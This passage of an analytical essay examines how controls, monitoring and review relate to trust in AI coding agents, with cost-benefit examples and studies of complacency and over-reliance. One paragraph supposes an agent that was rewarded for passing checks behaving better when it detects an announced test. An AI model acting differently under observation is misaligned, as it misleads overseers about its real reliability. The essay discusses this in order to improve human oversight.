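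So each hypothesis may be right about a different kind of trust. Malhotra's two studies, of the 2002 game and the 2011 disputes, would then fit together quite well, because a player in the game knows her partner is able to split $24 and can only doubt whether he wants to.

Imbert writes in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* that recent work has also moved from whether a contract exists to what it contains, but that many uncertainties remain. The history of the relationship could matter too. In *New Controls and the Development of Trust*, Douthit, Garrett and Way (2020) start from research suggesting that controls that get employees to cooperate also make them trust each other more. They predict that this happens if employees already know the task or the co-worker before the control is introduced. Their reason is that people tend to attribute a colleague's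 behaviour to his character and overlook the pressure he is under, which is much the same error Schweitzer's players made.

These findings should be applied to AI with care because the experiments concentrate on one part of trust. According to *A Review of Experimental Research on Organizational Trust*, which Oliver Schilke and Maurice Schweitzer co-wrote, experimenters have largely studied benevolence rather than ability or integrity. A team with a new coding agent usually worries more about the agent's ability.

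### Which mechanisms apply to an AI agent?

The first mechanism applies to AI without any assumptions about motives. If a control removes faults before anyone counts them, we can learn little about the agent from a good record.

For example, suppose a team wants to know whether its coding agent makes a serious fault in 4% of changes or in 8%. A reviewer fixes three in four of these faults without reporting them, so only 1% or 2% of finished changes have one. The chance of seeing 50 finished changes in a row without a serious fault is then about 61% if the agent's rate is 4% and 36% if it is 8%, so a clean record is only 1.7 times as likely at the lower rate. Without the reviewer, the chances would be about 13% and 1.5%, making a clean record more than eight times as likely at the lower rate.

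The team can avoid most of this problem if the reviewer records the faults she catches.

The second mechanism requires a trustee who minds being controlled. In Abraham and Krcal's experiment, workers' emotions and their beliefs about how much effort the manager expected both helped to explain why they worked less. We can't assume that an AI agent has either. An agent trained on human writing might conceivably imitate a worker who feels slighted, for instance if its instructions sound distrustful, but a team would have to test for that. The people who work with the agent are more likely to resent the controls. For example, a developer who has spent a month setting it up may take a new review rule as criticism of her.

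An agent can also behave differently under observation without resenting it. The partners who returned points in 88% of observed rounds and 35% of the others cooperated when it benefited them, and probably didn't mind being observed. If an agent was rewarded in training for passing checks and can tell when a check is coming, the team faces the same difficulty as the first players did, and announced tests could lead the team to trust the agent too much. The team would learn more from unannounced checks.

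The case that controls complement trust is stronger with AI than with people in one respect. Controls let a team try an agent before the team has any evidence about its work, and the agent is unlikely to resent them in a way that undermines the trial.

### Letting users change an algorithm's output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test. Participants could earn more for accurate predictions, and chose between using their own and those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentile points or when they could replace half of the predictions.

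People seem to have wanted some control over the model's predictions, but the amount mattered little to them. In a second study, they were nearly as keen on the model when they could move its predictions by only two points as when they could move them further. In a third study, people who could modify the predictions were more satisfied with the process and more inclined to believe that the model was better than they were.

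The 2018 model was a simple formula for a narrow task. In newer experiments, people correct systems that classify images or text. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan published three such experiments in July 2026, in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They wanted to explain their 2020 finding that people who corrected a system's errors trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy.

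In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which a simulated system had tried to find human faces. The system got 80% of the images right throughout. Everyone said whether each result was correct, and about half also had to correct the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces. Some participants believed the system was learning from their responses between rounds, although it never changed.

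Believing that they could influence the system made no significant difference to anything Honeycutt and her or his colleagues measured.

 

People who repaired the errors perceived a greater decline in the system than the other participants did. Their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower, though the reported p-value of 0.050 is right at the usual threshold. The test statistic given with it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057.

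The abstract also says that giving feedback lowered trust, but that drop comes from the 2020 study. The trust scores in this experiment show no significant effect. The two studies aren't fully independent, because two of the four groups in the new experiment consist of people from the 2020 study. With 107 people in four groups, the new experiment could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't settle whether giving feedback lowers trust.

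In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the classification, and some also chose better words. Feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. Everyone, including the people who gave no feedback, thought the system improved over time, although it was 80% accurate in every round.

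Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that repairing obvious errors makes people remember those errors, whereas choosing words feels more like teaching the system to think as they do. This may be right, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly vary how subjective the task was. The text system also explained itself, which the image system hardly did.

### More trust, or only more use?

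The 2018 and 2026 results may not conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Dietvorst's team found that control made a model far more attractive, but they mainly recorded which predictions people chose to use. Honeycutt's team found that control had no effect on trust, which they measured by asking whether people agreed with three statements: that the system performs reliably, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow. A person can agree with none of these statements and still use a system whose errors she can fix.

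Whether control raised trust in the 2018 studies depends on how trust is defined. If trust includes confidence in the available oversight, control clearly raised it. Under Lee and See's definition, choosing to use the model is reliance, which is weak evidence of trust. In the third study, people who could modify the model thought more highly of it, which is better evidence of trust.

On an independence definition, most of the increase doesn't count as trust. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so about a third of each group would presumably have accepted the model unchanged. Roughly another 40 in every 100 accepted it only because they could adjust it, like the manager who hands over work only with review. On an excluding definition, even less of the acceptance counts as trust, because anyone who adjusts a prediction is, to that extent, not trusting the model to make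 it.

Control could still build trust over time. Researchers could test this by letting one group modify a model for several weeks, then withdrawing the option and asking whether they would use the model unchanged. Suppose a third of people who never had the option would do so. If the share were the same in the group that lost it, control would only have made the model easier to use. A share of one half would support complementarity, while one fifth would suggest that control had crowded out trust, as it seems to have done when Malhotra and Murnighan's players lost their contracts.

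## Is checking less a sign of trust, and when is it a mistake?

Researchers who define trust as an attitude usually measure it with questionnaires, but they can also observe where people look. Someone who thinks well of an automatic system will probably look at it less and attend to something else. Human-factors researchers therefore often treat monitoring as an effect of trust, and use it to estimate how much people trust a system while working with it. Questionnaires can't capture changes in a driver's trust in real time, as Walker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*.

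This only works with a definition that keeps trust and monitoring separate, such as Lee and See's. Researchers then have to find out how closely the two are related.

### Milk pumps and self-driving cars

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) describes two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the pumps on automatic or control them by hand, and they rated how much they trusted the pumps. The more they trusted the automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on how well the plant ran.

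At least one attempt to repeat this work has failed. FORRT's entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* in an online atlas of replications lists a single replication, from 2021, whose results were inconsistent with the original. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes a replication with 12 male students and a reprogrammed version of the plant. Muir and Moray's operators began with something like faith in the automation, but its dependability best predicted trust among Lee's students more or less throughout.

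That is a problem for Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. It matters less for their finding about monitoring, because Lee's performance measures were the students' scores, how often they operated the pumps by hand, and how long they left them on automatic. None of these shows how often the students checked the pumps.

Studies of drivers better support the finding about monitoring. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) gave 35 people in a driving simulator a visually demanding task to do while the car drove itself. An eye tracker recorded how often they looked up to monitor the automation. People who reported more trust looked up less often, and as trust increased during the session, monitoring tended to decrease. The second result is more useful because a lifelong habit of glancing around can't easily explain a change within one session, although practice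 or boredom might. Walker and colleagues also found that drivers with more trust in an automated vehicle monitored the road less and paid more attention to a side task.

People who trust a system more tend to check it less, but the tendency may be too weak to reveal how much a particular person trusts it. In *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson recorded the eye movements of 24 people who had to watch automated gauges during a simulated flight. The correlation between a person's trust and the average time between their looks at the gauges was 0.34. Squaring that gives 0.12, so differences in trust account for only about 12% of the variation in how often people looked. Some of the rest is measurement error, but much of it probably comes from other influences on checking.

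### Other reasons to check less

Suppose a manager notices that a developer who used to read all of a coding agent's changes now reads half of them. The developer may have come to trust the agent, but he may also have been given a second project or moved to code where mistakes do less harm.

Other tasks compete with monitoring for people's time. If Hergeth and colleagues had given their drivers no side task, the drivers would presumably have looked at the road more often without trusting the car any less. A developer with three hundred changes waiting is in a similar position to a driver with a demanding side task.

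High workload also made people worse at noticing automation failures in an experiment reported in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019). The 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Reviewers of an agent's code may have the same difficulty, since a safety check the agent left out is probably harder to notice than one it added needlessly.

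The participants in that experiment divided their attention almost equally among the three kinds of display, although the worst failed six times as often as the best. Their gaze would therefore have been a poor measure of how much trust each display deserved. It might also have been a poor measure of how much they trusted each one, if they noticed the difference in reliability but kept scanning regularly anyway.

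How much people check also depends on what their employer tells them to check and how much effort checking takes. An operator can glance at a gauge in about a second, but a developer might need half an hour to understand a large change. If a better tool cut that to ten minutes, the developer would probably read more changes while trusting the agent as much as before.

A manager can treat a drop in checking as a sign of growing trust only if she has reason to think the developer's workload, instructions and tools, and the stakes of the work, have stayed about the same.

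### The complacency experiments

Checking less can also be a mistake, whatever the reason. Human-factors researchers use "complacency" to mean checking an automated system less often than would be best, given its faults and the time and effort checking takes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) also describes complacency as sub-optimal monitoring, and treats a person's general tendency towards it as similar to trust but distinct from it.

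*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine dealt with malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they had to notice when the routine failed. Its reliability was constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

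After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. A group that only had to monitor the automation detected failures very efficiently at every level of reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent, at least when they had other work to do at the same time.

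Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They report that both novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They link complacency to automation bias, in which people using a decision aid miss problems it doesn't flag, or follow its advice when it is wrong. They also report that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that attention plays a central part in both. If this is right, a company can't expect to solve the problem by hiring experienced reviewers and telling them to be careful.

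### What would an ideal observer have done?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a fault does not prove complacency. A person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so she will miss some faults even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked and show that she looked less often. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance, in an article about accident investigations called *Complacency*, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

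Suppose each failure stays visible for 10 seconds and an operator looks at the gauges every 20 seconds. She will see only about half of the failures. If steering and fuel demand so much attention that 20 seconds is the best interval she can manage, she isn't complacent. Moray called such an operator "eutectic", and one who looks more often than is best "sceptical".

Parasuraman and colleagues could not answer this objection with their 1993 experiment because they had inferred complacency from missed failures. Their only check on where people looked was informal viewing of video, which showed no systematic difference between the groups.

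Bagheri and Jamieson therefore repeated the experiment with an eye tracker. In each ten-minute block, the gauges malfunctioned 16 times. The automation corrected either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%) of the malfunctions, which left two or seven for the participant to notice within ten seconds. The automation's reliability stayed high for six participants, stayed low for another six, and alternated from block to block for the other 12.

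People whose automation had constant high reliability detected a smaller share of the failures than any other group. In the 1993 study, by contrast, the groups with constant high and constant low reliability did not differ significantly. Having fewer failures to find does not fully explain the poor result, because people with constant high reliability also did worse than the alternating groups in blocks where both had just two failures. They also went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group. But this gap grew only for the first three blocks and then shrank, whereas researchers had expected complacency to develop over long exposure to reliable automation.

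These people's trust ratings were not significantly higher than anyone else's. If they trusted the automation no more than the others did, something other than trust explains why they looked less. But the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference in trust, so this is weak evidence. With six people in each group, chance could also have affected the other comparisons.

### A model of the best way to look

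Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, went on to estimate how an ideal observer would have divided her attention:

1. They assumed that a person can look at one task at a time, for about a second, so her looks at the three tasks add up to at most one per second.
2. For each task they defined a cost between 0 and 1. For the gauges, it is the share of the automation's failures that she misses.
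3. They had people look at one task at a time at fixed intervals, to the beat of a metronome, and measured how the cost fell as the looks became more frequent.
4. They added up the three costs and found the division of attention with the lowest total.

The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same for high and low reliability. Nobody could quite achieve this, because people have to look away to press keys, but the strategy gives a standard for comparison.

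People whose automation had constant high reliability looked at the gauges in a significantly worse pattern than the ideal observer, while the groups whose automation alternated in reliability did not differ significantly from the ideal observer. By the eighth block, the constant-high group was monitoring about as well as the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson argue from this improvement that complacency does not explain the group's poor detection.

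The improvement is good evidence that complacency didn't keep growing, but people who looked too rarely during the first hour were still complacent for that hour by Moray's own standard. The improvement also doesn't explain the later misses, since this group kept detecting fewer failures even after its pattern of looking improved. Some people may have looked at a gauge without taking in what it showed.

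The standard depends on a debatable choice. Bagheri and Jamieson measured the share of failures missed rather than the number, so missing both failures in a reliable block counts as much as missing all seven in an unreliable one. Looking every 4.3 seconds gives about 140 looks in ten minutes, or 20 per failure with the less reliable automation and 70 with the more reliable one. If each missed failure did the same damage, a look at the more reliable automation would be worth only two sevenths as much, and an ideal observer might well look at it less, so some of the apparent complacency could have been good judgement.

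Later experiments have not settled the question. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that automation with more realistic reliability impaired monitoring. Monitoring got worse as people gained experience, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson saw it improve. In the 2019 experiment with 96 people, detection hardly varied between displays that were 70% and 95% reliable. Perhaps the automation failed often enough in the early experiments to keep reminding people to look, but not in Bailey and Scerbo's.

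All of these researchers studied people watching gauges, displays or similar instruments, where a check takes a moment and faults are easy to define. Reviewing an AI agent's work takes much longer, so the time spent on each check matters more.

### When is a single check worth its price?

For the team with the coding agent, we can work out what an ideal reviewer would do. Let *f* be the share of changes with a serious fault, *c* the share of those faults that a review catches, *L* the loss from a fault that gets through, and *R* the price of a review. The average cost of a change is then:

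without review: *fL*

with review: *R* + *f*(1 − *c*)*L*

Review is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller than the first. Subtracting the loss that remains after review from both sides leaves:

*fcL* > *R*

So the team should check when the fault rate times the share of faults caught times the loss per fault exceeds the cost of checking. With the earlier figures, a review saves 0.04 × 0.75 × $2,000 = $60 on average and costs $30. It would break even at a fault rate of $30 / (0.75 × $2,000) = 2%.

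| Fault rate | Average saving from a review | Price of the review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $60 | $30 | Check |
| 2% | $30 | $30 | Either |
| 1% | $15 | $30 | Skip |

At a fault rate of 1%, a team that stops reviewing isn't complacent. Over 1,000 unreviewed changes, it can expect ten serious faults, which would cost $20,000 in total. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost $30,000, plus $5,000 for the faults the reviewer missed. After each of the ten faults, someone could truthfully say that a reviewer would probably have caught it. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, as it does whenever people start from a fault and investigate whether somebody should have looked.

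The rule also explains why checking is an uncertain sign of trust. A developer's trust affects her decision only through her estimate of *f*, so she can trust the agent equally in two cases and check only one. If she puts the fault rate at 4%, the break-even loss is $1,000, so she should review a change that could cost $2,000 but not one that could cost $500. If other urgent work triples the value of her time, so that a review effectively costs $90, the break-even fault rate for the $2,000 change rises to 6% and she should review neither.

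A manager who sees the developer skip a $30 review of a $2,000 risk could infer that the developer puts the fault rate below 2%. But the inference holds only if the developer knows the other figures, agrees with them and acts on them, and most developers have never estimated any of them.

### Faults that cluster and reviewers who tire

If every change carries the same risk, then under the rule a team should review either all of them or none, depending on whether a review is worth the effort. In practice, teams often review only some changes, and they can have good reasons to do so.

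One reason is that faults cluster, as they did in the payment code in an earlier example. Some reviews can then be worthwhile even if the average fault rate is too low to justify any. Suppose an agent's overall fault rate is 1%, but the rate is 5.5% in the tenth of its changes that touch unfamiliar code and 0.5% in the rest. If the team applied the rule to the average rate, it would skip every review. But reviewing a change to unfamiliar code saves $82.50 on average, well over the price of the review, so the team should review those changes and skip the others.

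This only works if the team can tell which changes are risky. The gauges in the flight simulation gave no warning before a failure, so participants had no reason to look harder at one moment than at another. In another experiment, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, told operators how the automation's reliability depended on the context. In situations where people had previously done badly, these operators detected significantly more failures than participants in earlier experiments who had not been given this information. A comparison across experiments is weaker evidence than a comparison within one.

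Still, the result suggests that instructions can help if they tell people when to look. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's pessimism about instructions, which concerned errors with decision aids. A note that the agent struggles with dates and time zones gives a reviewer some idea where the next fault might be, which a general warning to stay alert doesn't do.

Reviewers also get tired. Psychologists who studied radar operators during the Second World War found that people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. With a fault rate of 4%, a review is worth $30 only if it catches at least 37.5% of serious faults. A reviewer who catches 75% in the morning may catch less than 37.5% by late afternoon. She should then stop or hand over to someone else, even though the agent's fault rate hasn't changed.

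A better agent may make this worse, because a reviewer who rarely finds faults has less reason to concentrate. Suppose the fault rate halves from 4% to 2%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from three quarters to a half as a result. The value of a review then drops from $60 to $20. A team that assumed she still caught three quarters of faults would estimate the value at $30 and think the reviews were just breaking even.

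### Checking in order to learn

A more basic difficulty with the rule is that the team doesn't know the fault rate in advance and learns it largely by checking. The consequences of a wrong estimate depend on whether it is too high or too low. If the team believes the rate is 4% when it is really 1%, it reviews everything and wastes $15 per change. But it will soon have evidence of its mistake, because in 200 reviews it would expect to catch six serious faults and will catch one or two.

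If a team believes that the rate is 1% when it is really 4%, it reviews nothing and loses $30 per change compared with reviewing. Without reviews, it learns of faults only when they do visible damage, which may take a long time or never happen. A security hole, for instance, may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Too much trust can therefore last longer than too little, because it leads to less checking.

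Updates make this problem recur. A team may have good evidence about last month's version of an agent, but the supplier may since have replaced the model behind it. The new version is probably better, but it could be worse at the team's work.

A check can be worth making just for the information it provides. Suppose an agent had a fault rate of 1% before an update, and the team thinks there is a one in five chance that the update has raised it to 4%. The expected rate is then 1.6%. At that rate, a review saves $24 on average but costs $30, so no single review is worth making on its own.

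Suppose the team reviews the first 50 changes anyway, at an average net cost of $6 each, or $300 in all, and continues only if it catches at least two serious faults. That will happen about 44% of the time if the fault rate has risen to 4%, and about 5% of the time if it is still 1%. On average, for each later change, the team gains about $2.67 from cases where it rightly keeps reviewing a worse agent and loses about $0.65 from cases where it needlessly keeps reviewing a good one.

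The net gain is about $2 per later change, so the 50 reviews pay for themselves if roughly 150 more changes follow before the next update. They are clearly worthwhile for a team that hands over a thousand changes a month, but not for one that hands over ten. This assumes that faults in unreviewed changes surface too late to teach the team anything. If they surfaced quickly, the team would learn from them too, and the reviews would be worth less.

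The team can test the system deliberately instead of waiting for informative work to arrive. In 2013 Robert Hoffman, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued that people should be able to probe a system to discover where it is competent and where it isn't, and should keep doing so as the system and their work change. They call this "active exploration for trusting". On this view, trusting is something people do continually, and checking is one of the ways they do it.

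By choosing the tests, a team can learn much more from fewer checks. Suppose it keeps 20 difficult tasks with known solutions, and the old version of the agent had a 10% chance of failing each one. If a worse version would have a 40% chance, the team could raise the alarm at five or more failures. It would then detect the worse version about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm about an unchanged version about 4% of the time. The 50 routine reviews detected the worse version only 44% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms. The team can also run the difficult tasks on an isolated copy of its code, where a failure does almost no harm.

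The disadvantage of testing an agent on difficult tasks is that they may not resemble its usual work. An update could make the agent better at hard puzzles but more careless with routine changes, and a team would discover this only by reading some of those changes. So a team with a well-tested agent still has a reason to read a few randomly chosen routine changes, even if it expects to find nothing wrong.

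## How does the definition change what counts as overtrust and over-reliance?

A developer can check an AI agent's work as much as she should while being badly wrong about how good the agent is. Another developer can know the agent's fault rate precisely and still check too little. Whether each of them overtrusts the agent, over-relies on it, both or neither depends on how we define the words, and the right remedy depends on which of these applies.

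Five developers use the coding agent from the earlier examples. One in 25 of its changes has a serious fault, which costs the team $2,000 if it goes undetected. A review costs $30 and catches three in four of these faults.

- A knows that the fault rate is 4%, and she reviews everything.
- B believes that it is 0.1%, and he reviews nothing.
- C knows that it is 4%, but she skips reviews because she has a deadline.
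- D believes that it is 0.1%, but company rules make him review everything.
- E knows that it is 4% and reviews everything, but she believes that her reviews catch 99% of serious faults.

The other four know that a review catches 75%.

| Developer | Faults expected to get through, per 10,000 changes | Faults that really get through | Average cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | $50 |
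| B | 10 | 400 | $80 |
| C | 400 | 400 | $80 |
| D | 2.5 | 100 | $50 |
| E | 4 | 100 | $50 |

B is behaving sensibly given what he believes. By his figures, a review saves $1.50 on average and costs $30. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that such a belief can strongly affect checking. When reviewers believed that 3% of drafts had errors but the true rate was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers worked from a prompt and may have been AI models, so the effect on people could be larger or smaller.

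A review saves $60 on average, so C is right to skip one only if the deadline raises its cost above $60. Suppose missing the deadline would cost the team $5,000. If she can meet it by skipping 100 reviews, each review effectively costs another $50, or $80 in all, and she should skip them. If she would have to skip 500, each effectively costs only another $10, or $40 in all, and she should do the reviews and miss the deadline.

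### What counts as over-reliance?

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance on large language models as relying on them beyond their capabilities. People do this when they accept incorrect outputs or delegate decisions inappropriately. Ibrahim and colleagues consider it a behaviour, not an attitude, and describe it as "the behavioral consequence of excessive trust".

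That describes B well, but not C, who checks just as little without trusting the AI too much. Ibrahim and colleagues recognise that people also rely on AI to save time and reduce their workload. But to say that C over-relies, they would have to give up the idea that over-reliance comes from excessive trust.

They use a broader test to count real cases. Three language models reviewed 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and an incident counted as over-reliance if all three agreed that people had relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This test doesn't depend on why someone failed to check. C's case would count as over-reliance unless her deadline was so important that doing no checking was adequate.

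Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, because many uses of language models, such as career advice, have no agreed correct answer. A person would over-rely if she relied on the model and didn't achieve what she wanted. This works less well for writing code, which is one of their examples. A would count as over-relying whenever a fault slipped past her, about once in every 100 changes, even though she knows all the odds and has no reason to do anything differently.

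Most experiments have the same limitation. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice, and find that the 22 studies they reviewed applied this idea in three ways. In ten studies, researchers considered only whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it (the "traditional" view). In another ten, they also considered the person's own first answer (the "appropriateness" view). If that answer was already wrong, accepting wrong advice may show only that the person and the AI happened to agree. In the last two, researchers considered whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse (the "dominance" view).

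The appropriateness view is hard to apply to a coding agent. In 20 of the 22 studies, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice, but a team uses an agent to avoid writing the code first. All three views also assume that a person considers the advice and then makes the final decision. B and C decide to merge each change without looking at it.

*AI Risk Atlas* (2025), which describes IBM's catalogue of AI risks, defines over-reliance much more narrowly. A person over-relies if she puts too much trust in a model and accepts output that is "likely incorrect". Each of the agent's changes is 96% likely to be sound, so none of the five developers over-relies on it by this definition, even though the team could lose $80 per change.

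| Test for over-reliance | Who over-relies |
|---|---|
| Behaviour caused by excessive trust | B |
| Relying without adequate checking | B, and C unless the deadline justifies it |
| Accepting an incorrect output | Everyone: B and C in 4 changes out of 100, the others in 1 |
| Accepting an output that is likely to be incorrect | Nobody |

The most useful test for a manager is whether a developer checked the changes adequately. She can apply it before anyone knows which changes are faulty, and a careless developer doesn't pass it just because he was lucky. Unlike a count of accepted faults, it also allows for good reasons not to check.

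### Four verdicts on overtrust

The four kinds of definition differ on what trust is, so they can disagree about whether a developer overtrusts the agent.

| Developer | Silent | Independence | Excluding | Including |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No |
| B | Overtrusts | Overtrusts | Overtrusts | Overtrusts |
| C | No | Probably not | Disputed | No |
| D | Overtrusts | Overtrusts | No | Overtrusts |
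| E | No | No | No | Overtrusts |

The silent column uses Lee and See's definition, which treats trust as an attitude toward the agent. B and D both think the agent is 40 times more reliable than it is, so both overtrust it. C doesn't, because her opinion of the agent is accurate. If she shouldn't have skipped the reviews, she over-relies without overtrusting, and D overtrusts without over-relying.

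An independence definition concerns what each developer would be willing to do without reviews. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the developers could write each change themselves, without serious faults, for $60 more than the agent charges. An unreviewed change from the agent has an expected loss of $80, so a developer who judged the agent correctly would take the work back if she could no longer review it. A and E would do so. B and D would leave the work with the agent, because they expect to lose only $2 per change. C is accepting the risk now, but probably because of her deadline and not because she expects the agent to do well.

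The silent and independence definitions can differ on whether a developer overtrusts an agent if she knows its fault rate is 4% but merges all its work unread, only because the money at risk isn't hers. On Lee and See's definition she doesn't overtrust it, because her opinion of it is accurate. On an independence definition she may overtrust it, because she is willing to risk more on the agent than its work justifies.

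If trust excludes checking, D can't overtrust the agent, since he reviews everything and so doesn't trust it at all. A supporter of this definition could reply, without contradiction, that D has a false belief about the agent's reliability, which is different from trusting it too much. But a company that uses this definition to look for overtrust will find B and miss D, although they believe the same thing. If the company then drops its review rule, D will stop reviewing and the cost of his work will rise from $50 to $80 per change.

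A version of the definition that allows partial trust would let the company find part of D's error. He still depends on the agent wherever his reviews miss something, and he expects to lose 50 cents per change from these misses when he actually loses $20. The company would learn that he underestimates this loss, but not how much he would lose without the reviews.

C's case is disputed because supporters of excluding definitions disagree about whether not checking is enough for trust. If it is, she trusts the agent, perhaps too much. On Nguyen's account it isn't enough, because trust requires an unquestioning attitude, and C worries about what might be in the code she merges.

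A definition that includes monitoring and control concerns the finished work, after any review. B, D and E all expect far fewer faults to get through than actually do, so all three overtrust the arrangement. E overtrusts only under this kind of definition. However, the definition doesn't distinguish D's mistake about the agent from E's mistake about the review, because their expected totals are so close. D expects 2.5 faults per 10,000 changes and E expects four, while the true figure is 100 for both.

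Mistakes can also cancel out, so that a developer's confidence in reviewed work is accurate but she still makes the wrong decision about paying for a review. Suppose a sixth developer, F, believes that the agent's fault rate is 2% and that a review catches half of the faults. She correctly expects 1% of reviewed changes to contain an undetected fault. But she values a review at only $20 (2% × 50% × $2,000), so she will refuse to pay $30 for one, and her costs will rise to $80 per change.

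The total can also look good when the agent is bad but the check is good, as with the earlier agent whose changes were sound only 80% of the time. A team could be right to feel confident in that arrangement while the reviewer is working, but if the reviewer were off sick, each change would cost an average of $400.

### Trusting the review too much

E's mistake doesn't affect her decision to review. She thinks each review saves $79.20 when it really saves $60, but both figures are well above $30. The mistake matters when she decides what else to do.

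Suppose a set of automatic tests would catch three quarters of the faults that E's reviews miss, at a cost of $5 per change. The tests are worth buying because they would save $15 per change, but E thinks they would save only 60 cents, so she turns them down. Or suppose the team considers giving the agent work in which a serious fault would cost $50,000, and a developer on the team could do that work safely for an extra $200 per change. Even with E's reviews, the agent's faults would cost $500 per change on average, but E expects them to cost $20, so she gives the work to the agent.

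People do make this kind of mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of programmers working with a coding agent (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants often missed defects that caused no visible failure while feeling highly confident. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee coding agents assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program). *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "illusion of accountability" when people can read a description of an agent's steps but still can't verify its work effectively.

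E's belief may once have been closer to the truth. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. If E measured her catch rate with an older agent that made more faults, that rate could now be too high.

She is unlikely to discover the problem from her own reviews. In 1,000 changes she would expect to find about 40 serious faults, but she will find about 30. Even if her reviews caught 99% of serious faults, she would find 30 or fewer about 7% of the time, so she could easily attribute the difference to chance.

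If E didn't already know the agent's fault rate, she would overtrust the agent as well as the review. She would find three faults in every 100 changes, believe she had missed almost none, and conclude that the agent's fault rate was about 3%.

The team could measure her catch rate by planting faults. Suppose it hides 20 serious faults among the agent's changes and treats two or more misses as a bad sign. A reviewer who catches 75% of faults would miss at least two about 98% of the time, while one who catches 99% would do so only about 2% of the time. Reviewers may notice planted faults more easily than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* also mentions, so if E catches only 15 of the 20, her true rate may be even lower than 75%.

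### Does the agent's performance cause the trust?

So far, overtrust has meant expecting too much. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) instead classifies trust by its cause. Trust in an AI system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

In one of their examples, a user trusts a system because it has an attractive interface. The interface is some evidence of quality, since a company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good system. But the user's trust is unwarranted, because he would trust the system just as much if it got worse and the interface stayed the same.

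Jacovi and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. Measure how much someone trusts the system.
2. Make the system better or worse.
3. Measure the trust again.

The more the trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose the supplier secretly alters the agent so that its fault rate doubles to 8%. A has been catching about three serious faults in every 100 changes and will now catch about six, so she will probably lower her opinion of the agent soon. B reads nothing, and his opinion won't change until a fault does damage that he notices and traces to the agent.

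The test also distinguishes B from D, who hold the same belief. D reviews everything, and he has a 95% chance of catching at least one serious fault in his first 100 changes. By his own figures, he should catch only about one in every 1,333. If he reads the code properly, his belief should not last long. If it lasts, his manager has reason to wonder how carefully he reads.

Jacovi and colleagues note that other researchers sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but the two can differ. Suppose someone believes that this agent's fault rate is 4% because she has confused it with another product whose rate is also 4%. Her trust is calibrated but unwarranted. This does no harm for now, but if an update raises the agent's fault rate, she will still believe it is 4%.

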